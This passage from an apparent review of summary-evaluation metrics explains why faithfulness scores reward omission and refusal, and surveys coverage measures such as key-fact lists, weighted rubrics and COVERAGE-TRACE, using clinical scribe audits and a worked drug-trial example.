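Real metrics give scores between 0 and 1 and have to combine them. SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck score each summary sentence separately, so deleting one sentence leaves the other scores unchanged. If the summary's score is the lowest of its sentence scores, deleting a sentence can never lower it, because the remaining sentences all score at least that high.

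If the summary's score is the mean, deletion can move it either way. Let $m$ be the mean of $n$ sentence scores, and delete a sentence with the score $s_k$. The mean changes by

$$\frac{m - s_k}{n - 1}$$

The score therefore falls only if the deleted sentence scored above average. What the sentence was about does not enter into the formula.

Here is a five-sentence summary of the drug trial, with invented but plausible scores:

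| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 412 adults over 65. | 0.98 |
| Drug X cut strokes by 20% in men. | 0.97 |
| Drug X had no effect on strokes in women. | 0.95 |
| Dangerous bleeding was several times as common on the drug as on placebo. | 0.60 |
| The authors consider the result tentative. | 0.90 |

The summary's mean score is 0.88. The bleeding warning is true but scores only 0.60, because it paraphrases loosely and requires the checker to compare 9 in 206 with 2 in 206, whereas the sentences at the top of the table nearly copy the source. Deleting the warning raises the mean to 0.95 and the minimum to 0.90. Deleting the number of participants instead would lower the mean to 0.855. A developer comparing these versions by mean score would conclude that the summary is better with the number of participants and worse with the safety warning.

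An editor who cared only about the score could keep deleting the lowest-scoring sentence, which would raise the mean to 0.967, then 0.975, then 0.98. Under either rule, the highest-scoring summary from these five sentences is "The trial enrolled 412 adults over 65", which leaves out what the drug does.

Unless they also score coverage, question-answering metrics that draw their questions from the summary do not penalize omissions either, because deleting a sentence from the summary also removes the questions based on it.

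### A test with a list of the relevant facts

Measuring how much unpenalized omission matters when people compare actual systems requires a list of the facts that each text should contain, and for most sources nobody has one. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) avoids this problem by using Formula 1 motor racing, where a program can use public timing data to list the facts behind each strategic decision. These facts include the laps on which a driver stopped for tyres, the types of tyre, the finishing position, and whether a move against a rival worked and how much time it gained.

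The full collection has 7,253 decisions from 157 races. For a test sample of 207, six language models received the data and explained the decisions in English, Spanish or Portuguese. Another language model split the explanations into claims, and a program checked the claims against the data. The list of facts made it possible to measure recall (coverage) as well as precision, and to combine the two in an F1 score, which has nothing to do with the sport. These are the results in Portuguese:

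| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 score | Claims per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 | 4.3 |
| gpt-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 | 6.4 |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 | 4.6 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 | 5.3 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 11.7 |

Santillana emphasizes grok-4.3, which has the highest precision but covers less than half of the facts and has the lowest F1 score. This reversal is weak evidence, because the model leads on precision by only 0.001 and trails on F1 by only 0.009. Claude-sonnet-4-6 is better evidence, with the lowest precision of the six models and the highest F1 score by a wide margin. In Spanish it again comes last on precision and first on F1, though its F1 lead over grok-4.3 is only 0.023. A ranking by precision alone would put it last in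 both languages, although it covered more of the facts than any other model.

In English, however, claude-sonnet-4-6 and grok-4.3 take the first two places on both measures, though in opposite order. Grok-4.3's recall falls from 0.838 in English to 0.462 in Portuguese, while its precision hardly changes, from 0.878 to 0.887. Santillana concludes that precision rewards abstention, meaning saying less to avoid being wrong. It might be more accurate to say that omission alone does not affect precision. Saying less raises precision when additional claims are more likely to be wrong than the ones a model has already made, as they may have been in claude-sonnet-4-6's long Portuguese explanations.

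To test whether the models left facts out because nobody had asked them to be complete, Santillana told five of them, in English, to state every fact that the data supported. Mean recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and recall rose for only two models. For grok-4.3, recall fell from 0.84 to 0.27 while precision stayed at 0.88. Santillana writes that the longer answers reduced precision somewhat, but in the paper's figures precision stayed level or rose for all five models, so a metric that measured only precision would have recorded a slight improvement.

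It is strange that asking for completeness would lead to such a large loss of content, and a scoring fault could have the same effect. Santillana describes such a fault in an earlier run, where failed calls to the claim-splitting model counted as zeros and reversed a ranking until new runs corrected it. The loss of content is some evidence against blaming the original prompt, but it needs to be replicated before anyone concludes that asking for completeness makes summaries less complete.

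A smaller test used US weather records, 150 in each language. In English, grok-4.3 again had the highest precision (0.945) but covered only 0.508 of the facts, while DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest precision (0.864) and covered 0.850. The pattern is therefore not limited to racing, though a forecast contains only a few facts that a summary could omit.

The study has one author and no human judges. Its automatic precision score correlated moderately (0.55) with the verdicts of a separate language model. The list of facts is complete only for the types of fact the program was built to extract, so the check misses other types of claim. One explanation received a perfect precision score even though it named the driver as Verstappen and mentioned a title fight, neither of which was in the data.

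The facts also fill much the same slots in every race, so a model can learn to reproduce them. Small models trained on template sentences of this kind reached a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.97 with only 5.6 claims per explanation. A short text can evidently achieve high coverage if the writer knows in advance which facts count, but summarizers of trial reports or court judgments rarely know this.

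### Refusals that score as faithful

Refusing to answer is the extreme case of saying less. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (*Not All Needles Are Found*, 2026) planted invented facts in condensed versions of Balzac's novels and gave four language models quizzes of 30 questions. The quizzes tested whether a model could find the planted facts, draw inferences from them, and avoid making up an answer when the text contained none. They called this last ability faithfulness. They ran every quiz with an ordinary prompt and with one that added "Don't make it up".

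At ChatGPT-5-mini's maximum input length, the added instruction raised the model's faithfulness from 73% to 90%, but lowered the share of planted facts it found from 89% to 72% and the share of correct inferences from 88% to 68%. In one quiz, where the planted facts lay mostly around the middle of the text, faithfulness rose from 80% to 100% while both other scores fell from 60% to zero. That quiz had few questions of each type, but any model that replies "not mentioned" to everything will get 100% for faithfulness, because it never invents anything. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this "Faithfulness Masking".

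Caution does not always reduce extraction this much. With the same instruction at its own maximum length, Deepseek-v3.2-chat gained about three points of faithfulness and lost two points of extraction. The faithfulness score alone does not distinguish a model that has learned when to refuse from one that refuses too often.

*A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information* (2024) tested three models on intensive-care records. Evaluators found four hallucinations in GPT-4's summaries and none in those by ChatGPT and Llama 2. The study attributes this difference to the summaries by ChatGPT and Llama 2 being less comprehensive, so they contained fewer statements that could have been wrong.

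### How often summaries omit what matters

Clinical notes offer the best data, because several groups have checked notes by AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the record. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) tested two commercial products on scripts based on real visits, which people read aloud. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven products on eight acted consultations. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) asked physicians at a Californian health system to rate notes from their own visits. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three products. It then had a language model propose errors and instructed two models to refute each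 one if they defensibly could.

| Audit | Notes | Who identified the errors | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 44 | Medical residents who had read the scripts aloud | 83% and 54% (one figure per product) |
| Draper and colleagues | 56 | Researchers with a transcript | 83.8% |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 | The physicians who had seen the patients | 45% |
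| Fox and colleagues | 565 | Language models told to refute doubtful errors | 23.1% |

Much of this spread probably comes from the reviewers' standards. When Fox and colleagues replaced their strict instruction with a lenient one on a fifth of the notes, the share of proposed errors that the models upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The strict instruction allowed the models to dismiss an error as immaterial or as normal documentation practice, and missing facts seem especially easy to dismiss that way. In their companion paper on language-model judges, Fox and colleagues say that the strict standard probably undercounts omissions. The two largest audits give similar results when we count notes instead of errors. Taylor and colleagues found omissions in 18% of notes, and Fox and colleagues found them in 15.4%.

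The omissions that remained after the strict review were not trivial. In one consultation, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note recorded the resulting advice and no diagnosis. A perfect entailment checker would pass such a note as long as every statement in it was true to the conversation.

Omissions are on average less serious than hallucinations, which counts in favour of precision metrics. Doctors working with Draper and colleagues rated 5.3% of omissions as severe, compared with 18.8% of hallucinations. But omissions were so common that even a perfect precision metric would have missed about five in six errors, including 60% of the severe ones. Physicians in the Californian study reported a more even balance, with seven severe omissions and nine severe hallucinations.

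Not every missing fact is an error, and clinicians also leave facts out of the notes they write themselves. Fox and colleagues compared 53 clinician-written notes with the transcripts of the consultations and found 1,030 discrepancies, of which 574 were missing facts. Clinicians also disagree about which omissions matter. In a test of *OmitEHR*, two clinicians each reviewed ten possible omissions for each of 25 model-written hospital summaries. They agreed on at least one meaningful omission in 24 of the summaries, but they agreed on only 71 of the 141 possible omissions that at least one of them considered meaningful.

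In one setting, errors instead outnumbered omissions. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) tested a scribe that used video as well as audio to record medication histories. Of 2,160 data points, it got 36 wrong and left out 10. A medication history has known fields, such as name, strength and directions, which serve as a checklist much like Santillana's list of racing facts. This checklist and the camera may each explain part of the difference.

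Book summaries have no such checklist. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired people who had already read at least one of 26 recent novels to assess summaries by five language models, all now old. Depending on the model, readers judged 69% to 91% of the claims faithful but faulted 52% to 85% of the summaries for omissions. These figures are not directly comparable, because a summary contains roughly 20 or more claims and one wrong claim is enough to draw a complaint. Readers complained about factual errors in 58% to 85% of the summaries, about as often as they complained about omissions.

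Claude 3 Opus had both the highest share of faithful claims and the fewest complaints about omissions. Among the other models, the share of faithful claims predicted completeness poorly. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo had nearly the same share, about 78%, but readers complained of omissions in 65% of GPT-4's summaries and 81% of GPT-4-Turbo's. Only 69% of Mixtral's claims were faithful, yet readers complained of omissions in 65% of its summaries, the same rate as for GPT-4.

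### One score among several

Defenders of these metrics can reply that nobody designed faithfulness to measure completeness. Human raters have long scored consistency and relevance separately, and correcting invented facts requires a different fix from restoring omitted ones. Merging the two scores can mislead the people who use the result. Fox and colleagues cite a test, supported by the UK medicines regulator, in which a language model evaluated summaries of X-ray reports. The model marked omissions as a lack of grounding in the source, whereas radiologists distinguished between the two problems.

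This reply is sound as advice on designing an evaluation, and some evaluations follow it. In a study for the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, journalists judged more than 3,000 answers that AI assistants gave to questions about the news. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), they rated accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, and context as distinct criteria. The full report by the EBU and BBC found a significant problem of some type in 45% of the answers, most often with sourcing (31%). The EBU found major accuracy problems in about a fifth of the answers, so a study that rated only accuracy would have missed more than half of the faulty ones.

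The reply works less well when the faithfulness score is used by itself. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* (2026) splits each generated note into atomic claims, has GPT-4o check them against the transcript, and defines the hallucination rate as one minus precision. The name is fair, but a note containing only one claim has a hallucination rate of zero if that claim is true, so the rate measures quality only when combined with some measure of completeness.

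A person who reads and signs the note could check for omissions. Biro and colleagues doubt that this is easy, because a reviewer has to remember the conversation to notice an omission but can see an invented detail on the page. A later experiment by Biro's group, reported by Fox and colleagues, is somewhat encouraging: physicians reviewing notes with planted errors caught omissions about as often as objective errors. This helps only if somebody reviews the note carefully. In the Californian pilot, physicians left 15% of the notes with editing data unchanged, though some of those may have needed no changes.

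No such reader is involved when a developer uses the score as a training reward or to choose between continuations, as Harary and colleagues describe. If the reward is only mean sentence support, the summary of the drug trial scores 0.88 with its bleeding warning and 0.95 without it. A developer can offset this by adding a reward for coverage, but then has to decide how much weight to give the bleeding warning.

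## Metrics that score what a summary leaves out

To count the omitted bleeding warning, a metric must start from the source instead of the summary. QuestEval's source-side questions were an early attempt at this. Most later metrics use a list of key facts, short statements that a good summary should include. A person or a program writes the list, a checker tests whether the summary states each fact, and the score is the share of facts stated.

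### Coverage of the drug trial

Let $K$ be the list, $w_k$ the weight of key fact $k$, and $c_k$ a number that is 1 if the summary $S$ states $k$ and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\text{coverage}(S) = \frac{\sum_{k \in K} w_k \, c_k}{\sum_{k \in K} w_k}$$

The test for $c_k$ is usually entailment again, but in the opposite direction: the checker tests whether the summary entails each key fact. Here are five key facts for the drug trial, with one possible set of weights:

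| Key fact | Weight | In A? | In D? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X cut strokes by 20% in men | 3 | yes | yes |
| It had no effect in women | 3 | no | yes |
| Serious bleeding was more common on the drug | 3 | no | yes |
| The authors call the result preliminary | 1 | no | yes |
| The trial tested adults over 65 | 1 | yes | yes |

Summary A covers two of the five facts, so it scores 0.40 with equal weights and 4/11, or 0.36, with the weights in the table. Summary D covers all five and scores 1.0 with any weights, even though its order and repetition could mislead a hurried reader.

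Those two scores for A are close, but other weights would change its score a lot. Someone who cared mainly about whether the drug works might give the benefit in men a weight of 5 and every other fact a weight of 1. A would then score 6/9, or 0.67.

B ("Drug X cuts strokes by 20%") scores low under any of these weights. A strict checker finds none of the five facts in it, because a 20% cut overall does not entail a 20% cut in men. A lenient checker might accept the first fact, which would give B a score of 0.20 with equal weights. Coverage can catch a lost qualifier, but a reader who saw only the score might think B was incomplete rather than false.

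The deletion argument also works in reverse. Adding a sentence to a summary can't lower its coverage, because a text that entails a fact still entails it when more is added. A copy of the whole source has perfect coverage and perfect precision, so the evaluation needs a separate way to favor shorter summaries.

### Lists for summaries

*FineSurE* (Song, Su et al., 2024) turned this procedure into prompts for a language model. It limits each key fact to one piece of information with at most two or three entities. GPT-4 receives the list of key facts and the summary. For each fact, it returns "yes" or "no" and the numbers of the summary sentences that express it. Completeness is the share of key facts with at least one matching sentence. Conciseness is the share of summary sentences that match at least one key fact. In the paper's example, a three-sentence summary expresses three of four key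 facts, and one of its sentences matches none, so its completeness is 75% and its conciseness is two thirds.

A copy of a long source would score low on conciseness, but D would not, because even its padding ("where men would otherwise have had five, they had four") restates a key fact.

Song and colleagues tested FineSurE on 2,500 news summaries from 25 systems. People had already written key facts for these articles and marked which ones each summary contained. FineSurE's completeness score correlated with the human score at 0.688 when it used the human-written key facts and at 0.571 when it used a list written by GPT-4. G-Eval, in which GPT-4 rates the whole summary without a list, reached only 0.314. That comparison is a little unfair because G-Eval has no completeness rating, so Song and colleagues used its coherence rating instead. But they report that versions with adapted prompts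 also did worse.

The 0.688 figure is probably higher than a new user would get, because the metric and the human scores used the same list of facts. GPT-4's only possible errors were in matching those facts to sentences. When GPT-4 writes the list, its choice of facts can also differ from what people consider important. The choice of list made less difference when Song and colleagues ranked whole systems by their average scores (the rank correlation was 0.949 with the human list and 0.905 with GPT-4's).

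Annotation costs less when models write the list of key facts and people check it. For *UniSumEval*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) took 225 texts from nine domains, including news, medical papers and meetings. GPT-4-turbo proposed key facts, three other models helped filter them, and human annotators judged whether the remaining 2,673 were correct, relevant and significant. The annotators rejected only 164. But their task was only to judge the proposed facts, so any caveat that GPT-4-turbo overlooked would be missing from the list.

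The annotators agreed well about whether a proposed fact belonged on the list (0.88, where 1 is perfect). They agreed less about whether a summary sentence expressed a given fact (0.58 on a different measure of agreement, and 0.41 for medical papers). So matching a summary to the list takes judgment even after the list has been accepted.

Summaries by nine older models averaged 91.1% for faithfulness and 50.4% for completeness. For long texts other than dialogues, the averages were 93.1% and 31.7%. Santillana found the same kind of gap using a complete list of racing facts. A long text has more key facts, and a short summary may be right to drop the minor ones, so not all of the gap is a fault in the summaries. Lee and colleagues counted every key fact equally, which they name as a limitation.

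### Lists for open questions

An answer to a question may have no single source. Researchers who study such answers check them against the web, where it is much less clear what a complete answer contains. One measure, F1@K, avoids the problem by counting. As Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, its recall for an answer $y$ is

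$$\text{recall}(y) = \min\left(1, \frac{n(y)}{K}\right)$$

Here $n(y)$ counts the supported facts in the answer, regardless of their importance, and an answer with $K$ of them earns full marks. If $K$ is 5, A's two facts give it 0.40. It could reach 1.0 without mentioning women or bleeding, by adding that the trial had 412 participants, that 206 of them took a placebo and that a Dr Lee commented on it. According to Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, $K$ is the median number of claims that a group of models produces, so what counts as a complete answer depends partly on how many claims those models tend to make.

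Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *VERIFACT* that using one $K$ for all questions is too easy on simple questions and too hard on complex ones. Their benchmark, FactRBench, has a separate list of reference facts for each of 1,096 questions. For the 649 questions that users had asked chatbots, each list contains every fact from four language models' answers that a web search confirmed. For the 447 questions from Reddit forums such as r/askscience, the facts come from highly rated human answers.

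One of the questions is why English is not the official language of the United States, given that its official documents are in English. Llama 3.1-70B replied, correctly, that the country has no official language at the federal level, but gave no reason. The answer scored 100 for precision and 33.72 for recall.

Recall seems to depend heavily on whether the list came from models or people. GPT-4o's recall was 77.1% against lists from models and 16.5% against lists from people, while its precision hardly differed (85.1% and 80.7%). GPT-4o was one of the four models that supplied facts, which inflates the 77.1% figure. But Mistral-123B supplied none, and its recall also fell, from 67.3% to 16.6%. The two sets contain different questions, so some of the drop may have other causes. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the greater variety of human answers.

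A list of key facts can also mislead when a fact in it is incomplete. Liu and colleagues examined 451 facts that an earlier tool, SAFE, had extracted from model answers. They found that 12.7% were incomplete, and about half of those had lost a condition. For example, one answer said the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewelry disappeared, but the extracted fact left out the condition. In the drug trial, a careless extractor might shorten the first key fact to "drug X cut strokes by 20%". The false summary, B, would then state that fact and the true one, A, strictly would not, so B would score higher.

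VeriFact is an extraction method in which three models flag incomplete facts and a model then rewrites them with the missing context. On answers chosen because they produced many incomplete facts, GPT-4o judged 22.5% of VeriFact's facts incomplete, compared with 56.7% of SAFE's.

### Weights and rubrics

Jafari and colleagues have a language model set the weights. It rates each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question ($r_k$) and from 1 to 5 for salience, meaning its importance among all the facts ($s_k$). The weight is

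$$w_k = \alpha \, \frac{r_k - 1}{4} + \beta \, \frac{s_k - 1}{4}$$

and it enters the coverage formula above. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two ratings. Suppose both are 1 and the question is "Does drug X prevent strokes?" A model might rate the benefit in men 5 and 5, which gives a weight of 2, and the bleeding 2 and 4, which gives a weight of 1. If the question were "Should I take drug X?", the relevance of the bleeding might rise to 5 and its weight to 1.75. The question supplies some of the information about what matters, whereas a request to summarize a document usually supplies none.

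Jafari and colleagues found that models were better at covering a few highly important facts than the full list, so some of the omissions that an unweighted score penalizes are minor. They also conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall, but their figures support this only in part. On the LongForm question set, GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 33.4% and a recall of 7.2%. On another set, LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

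Precision on biographies never exceeded 14.1%. The retrieved passages neither supported nor contradicted most of the models' claims. Many of those claims may be true, which would mean that the passages and the list of reference facts drawn from them were incomplete.

Some requirements don't fit a list of separate facts. A good answer to "Which dishes use this ingredient?" names several dishes, but no particular dish is required. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAMUT, a benchmark designed to handle such cases. It has 1,813 questions about everyday photographs, mostly from smart glasses. For each question, a structured rubric records which facts are essential, which lists are open-ended and which steps must come in order. Fixed rules then convert the rubric into simple checks for a language model to apply. For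 instance, an essential list of seven acceptable dishes becomes one essential check ("mention at least 2 of the following") and seven less important ones, one per dish.

Every check belongs to one of three tiers, with weights of 0.6 (answer-critical), 0.3 (valuable) and 0.1 (context). If the first three facts about drug X are critical, the authors' caution is valuable and the age group is context, A scores

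$$0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.3 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.30$$

GAMUT also distinguishes a missing fact from a contradicted one. If an answer meets $M$ checks in a tier, partially meets $P$, misses $N$ and contradicts $C$, its score for that tier is

$$\frac{M + 0.5P - 2C}{M + P + N + 2C}$$

An answer that meets six of ten checks and omits the other four scores 0.60. If it gets one of those four wrong instead of omitting it, its score falls to 4/11, or 0.36. A model therefore gains nothing by filling gaps with wild guesses. But false claims about matters outside the rubric don't lower the score, so it cannot replace a check for precision.

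Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models tested, at 58.7%. Its answers missed 29.2% of the checks and contradicted 4.1%. Its score rose to 73.7% when the question named the object in the photograph, so some of these errors reflect trouble recognizing the object. Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the questions and rubrics, which people then revised, and judged the answers. The ranking was identical with Claude Opus 4.8 as judge, which is good evidence against a biased judge, but the rubrics may still favour the kind of fact that Gemini tends to include.

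### Searching for the gaps

Dejl and colleagues compared three ways to find what an answer has left out, given a question and a set of background texts:

- In the NLI method, a language model splits everything into atomic claims, discards irrelevant ones and tests pairs of claims for entailment. A claim from the background texts is missing if no claim in the answer leads to it through a chain of entailments.
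- In the question-answering method, a model writes questions about all the texts, answers them from each text separately and compares the answers.
- In the end-to-end method, a single prompt contains the question, the texts and the answer, and the model lists what the answer covers and what it lacks.

The NLI method is laborious, needing 2,360 comparisons when the answer has 10 claims and the background texts have 40. It was also the least accurate method for each of the five language models on both datasets that Dejl and colleagues used. In these datasets, the background texts contradict each other and it is known which of them each answer reflects, so they measured how often a method's score was consistent with that knowledge. The best end-to-end version averaged 0.85 and the best question-answering version 0.81. In a manual check of 50 cases, the output was fully correct in 88% for the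 end-to-end method, 66% for question answering and 48% for NLI.

The NLI method probably performs poorly because it compares claims out of context. The end-to-end method uses a single prompt, which preserves the context, but its results depend more on the choice of model. Across the five models, average performance had a standard deviation of 0.044 for the end-to-end method and 0.009 for question answering. With long texts, the end-to-end method sometimes failed to match two statements of the same fact when they were worded differently.

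These tests are also fairly easy in one respect, because an answer that omits one side of a contradiction has an obvious gap, while a missing side effect in a long report may not stand out. The scores also have no fixed scale. On ordinary questions, the same model's answers scored 0.71 with the question-answering method and 0.83 with the end-to-end method, probably because the question-answering method divided the content into finer pieces.

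*COVERAGE-TRACE* takes an entirely different approach. It alters a fact in the source and measures whether the summary becomes less probable:

1. Choose a target fact and find the words in the source that express it. For the bleeding, they could be "9 of 206".
2. Replace those words with a plausible alternative of the same kind, such as "3 of 206". Leave the rest of the source, and the whole summary, as they were.
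3. Give a language model the original source and have it calculate the probability of each successive token of the summary. Average the logarithms of these probabilities. Then do the same with the altered source.
4. Subtract the second average from the first.

If the summary $S$ has $T$ tokens $s_1, \dots, s_T$, the source is $X$ and the altered source is $X'$, then

$$\ell(S \mid X) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(s_t \mid X, s_{<t}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X')$$

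D contains the words "9 of 206", which become surprising once the source has "3 of 206", so $\Delta$ should be large. A contains nothing about bleeding, so $\Delta$ should be close to zero. A small $\Delta$ therefore suggests omission. The full method averages $\Delta$ over up to three replacements.

The test set has 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair states the target fact, and the other is a lightly edited version without it. The method's AUROC for detecting the missing fact was between 0.764 and 0.825 across four language models, where guessing would score 0.5. The best competing method, an NLI model that tested whether the summary entailed the fact, reached 0.640. Altering the wrong part of the source lowered the method's AUROC almost to chance, so the signal comes from the target fact. Deleting the fact from the source worked about as well as a single replacement.

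Much of the signal, however, comes from wording. As a control, the researchers replaced the target words with synonyms and subtracted the effect from $\Delta$. AUROC then fell to between 0.591 and 0.624 on the 76 pairs with usable paraphrases. The closest comparison is the single-replacement version, which scored between 0.713 and 0.779 on all 80 pairs. In one pair, changing "simple" to "straightforward" in the source reversed the order of the two summaries. After the adjustment, the method does no better than the NLI model's 0.640, though no one applied a similar control to the NLI model.

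Twelve of the pairs in the test set have construction defects, although removing them changes the results little. In some pairs, the "omission" is only a vaguer phrase, such as "a large share" instead of "nearly three quarters".

A summary's probability can also depend on a fact the summary doesn't state. Suppose the altered source reports that drug X works equally well in women. The words "in men" in A would then be an odd choice, and A might become less probable even though it doesn't mention women. The method would then wrongly count the result in women as covered.

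### Who decides what matters

*COVERAGE-TRACE* has the user choose the target fact, and every other metric here also relies on a person or a model to choose. This reliance is the main objection to measuring coverage. Every summary leaves out most of its source, so a low score may only mean that the summary and the chosen facts reflect different priorities.

One way to avoid choosing which facts matter is to penalize every missing fact, but this can weaken a metric's agreement with expert ratings. *Focus On Facts* describes a similarity model trained to place a text closer to a rewrite that kept all the facts than to a near-copy with one fact changed. Training lowered the correlation between the model's similarity scores for news articles and their summaries and experts' consistency ratings from 0.206 to 0.020. The correlation with relevance ratings fell from 0.412 to 0.120.

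A faithful summary contains a subset of the source's facts, but the training rewarded only texts with the same facts, so the omission penalty described earlier is a plausible cause of the drop. Other causes may have contributed, because the correlation with fluency also fell to almost zero and the trained model gave high similarity scores to many pairs of texts that had little in common. Still, a metric that penalizes all omissions equally is unlikely to be very useful for summaries.

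Letting a language model choose the important content carries a different risk, which is that it may give low priority to details such as study design. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 13 models, up to GPT-4o, summarize texts in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, on the assumption that a model drops the least important content first. For clinical trial abstracts, the study's topic and the condition being treated appeared even in the 10-word summaries. The study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more.

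The models were consistent from one run to the next, and models from different companies often agreed as closely as models from the same company. But their choices correlated only weakly with ratings from 18 human experts. The models' own ratings of importance also didn't match their choices when summarizing, which is a problem for any metric that gets its weights by asking a model for ratings.

If models prioritize the same facts, a list from one model will tend to leave out the same facts as another model's summary, so the summary will look complete. FactRBench's results fit this explanation. All twelve models covered 52.0% to 77.1% of the facts on the lists from models, but only 12.7% to 17.5% of those on the lists from people.

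Past human summaries can also guide judgments of what is important. *OmitEHR* uses the records of 5,000 hospital admissions, each with a summary by a clinician. GPT-5-mini labelled 2.9 million sentences from the records by whether the clinician's summary reflected them, and a smaller model learned to predict these labels. For a new admission, the system uses these predictions to rank the record's sentences by importance, then checks whether the AI-written summary reflects the top 100.

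When the two clinicians reviewed the system's ten suspected omissions per summary, at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6. For a version in which GPT-5-mini rated importance directly, the average was 3.3. Learning importance from what clinicians write therefore worked better than asking a model to rate it, at least in this sample of 25 admissions. But if clinicians routinely fail to mention a certain side effect, the system will learn to rank it low.

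Measuring only precision also involves a judgment about what matters, because it gives every omitted fact a weight of zero. That weight is clearly wrong for the bleeding in the drug trial. A list of key facts at least lets readers see the judgment and dispute it.

Different readers may also need different lists. For a 70-year-old man deciding whether to take drug X, the result in women might have a weight of zero, while the other facts keep their weights from the table. Summary A would then score 4/8, or 0.50. For a 70-year-old woman, the result in men would have a weight of zero and the result in women a weight of 3, so the same summary would score 1/8, or 0.13.

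## Lost qualifiers, hedges and limits of scope

Summary A leaves out whole facts, whereas B ("Drug X cuts strokes by 20%") leaves out only a few words. Cutting words from a sentence can weaken or strengthen its claim, and simple logic usually determines which.

### Which deletions preserve entailment

Deleting a modifier usually makes a phrase more general, as when "patients over 65" becomes "patients". *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) uses the concept of monotonicity to explain the consequences. A position in a sentence is upward monotone if putting a more general phrase there keeps the sentence true. The noun after "some" is in such a position, because "some dogs bark" entails "some animals bark". In a downward monotone position, only a more specific phrase is sure to keep the sentence true. Negation, "few" and "without" create downward monotone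 positions, as does "every" for the noun that follows it.

Let $O$ be the patients over 65, $P$ all the patients and $I$ everyone who improved, so that $O \subseteq P$. Then

$$O \cap I \neq \emptyset \;\Rightarrow\; P \cap I \neq \emptyset \qquad \text{but} \qquad O \subseteq I \;\not\Rightarrow\; P \subseteq I$$

If somebody over 65 improved, some patient improved. If everybody over 65 improved, the younger patients may still have got worse. The same test sorts other deletions:

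| With the qualifier | Without it | Entailed? |
|---|---|---|
| Some patients over 65 improved | Some patients improved | yes |
| All patients over 65 improved | All patients improved | no |
| Most patients over 65 improved | Most patients improved | no |
| The drug caused severe bleeding | The drug caused bleeding | yes |
| The drug did not cause severe bleeding | The drug did not cause bleeding | no |

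The last two rows omit the same word. Omitting it from a report of harm is safe, but omitting it from a denial of harm gives readers a reassurance that the source doesn't support.

Deletion is unsafe in many positions. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) quotes MacCartney's 2009 remark that constructions which are not upward monotone are "surprisingly widespread". These constructions include if-clauses and superlatives. For a few words, the logic itself is in dispute. "Many", for example, can mean a large number or a large share. Suppose 60 of 80 patients over 65 improved, and none of the other 920 patients did. "Many patients over 65 improved" is true on both readings. "Many patients improved" is true if 60 is a large number, but false if "many" means a large share of the 1,000.

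Hedges, conditions and attributions apply to a whole claim instead of narrowing the group it covers. "Drug X may cut strokes" can be a fair statement of the evidence even if the drug turns out to be useless. "If taken daily, drug X cuts strokes" leaves open what happens to people who take it once a week, and "Dr Lee said the drug works" can be true even if Dr Lee was wrong. None of these entails the claim without its qualifier. The exact word matters, since "Dr Lee proved that the drug works" does entail that it works. Similarly, "pneumonia" follows from "severe pneumonia" but not from "possible pneumonia".

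A perfect entailment checker would reject many summaries that drop a qualifier, so metrics miss those errors because real checkers are imperfect. But even a perfect checker can miss an added hedge. If "may" means only that something is possible, "the drug cuts strokes" entails "the drug may cut strokes", so the checker would pass a summary that makes a solid result sound doubtful.

### Generic sentences

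B is harder to classify because it contains no "all", "most" or "some". Linguists call such generalizations generics and disagree about when they are true. People accept "ducks lay eggs", although only adult females do, but reject "ducks are female", which is true of more ducks. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, describe generics as semantically underdetermined because a sentence like "children like sweets" may refer to some, most or all children.

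B has at least three readings. It could mean that the drug cuts strokes by 20% on average across everyone who takes it, or that it does so in every major group of patients. The source entails neither of these. B could also mean that the drug has this effect in the patients it works for, just as "ducks lay eggs" is true even though only adult females lay them. The source does entail this third reading, so a perfect checker that read B this way would pass it.

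The 20% figure favours the average reading, which makes B unfaithful. Without the figure, the case for rejecting B is weaker, because "Drug X cuts strokes" is also true on the average reading. A benefit in men and none in women still lowers the total. The sentence would mislead a woman just as much, though. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such sentences differently, so a survey of readers can't easily settle the matter.

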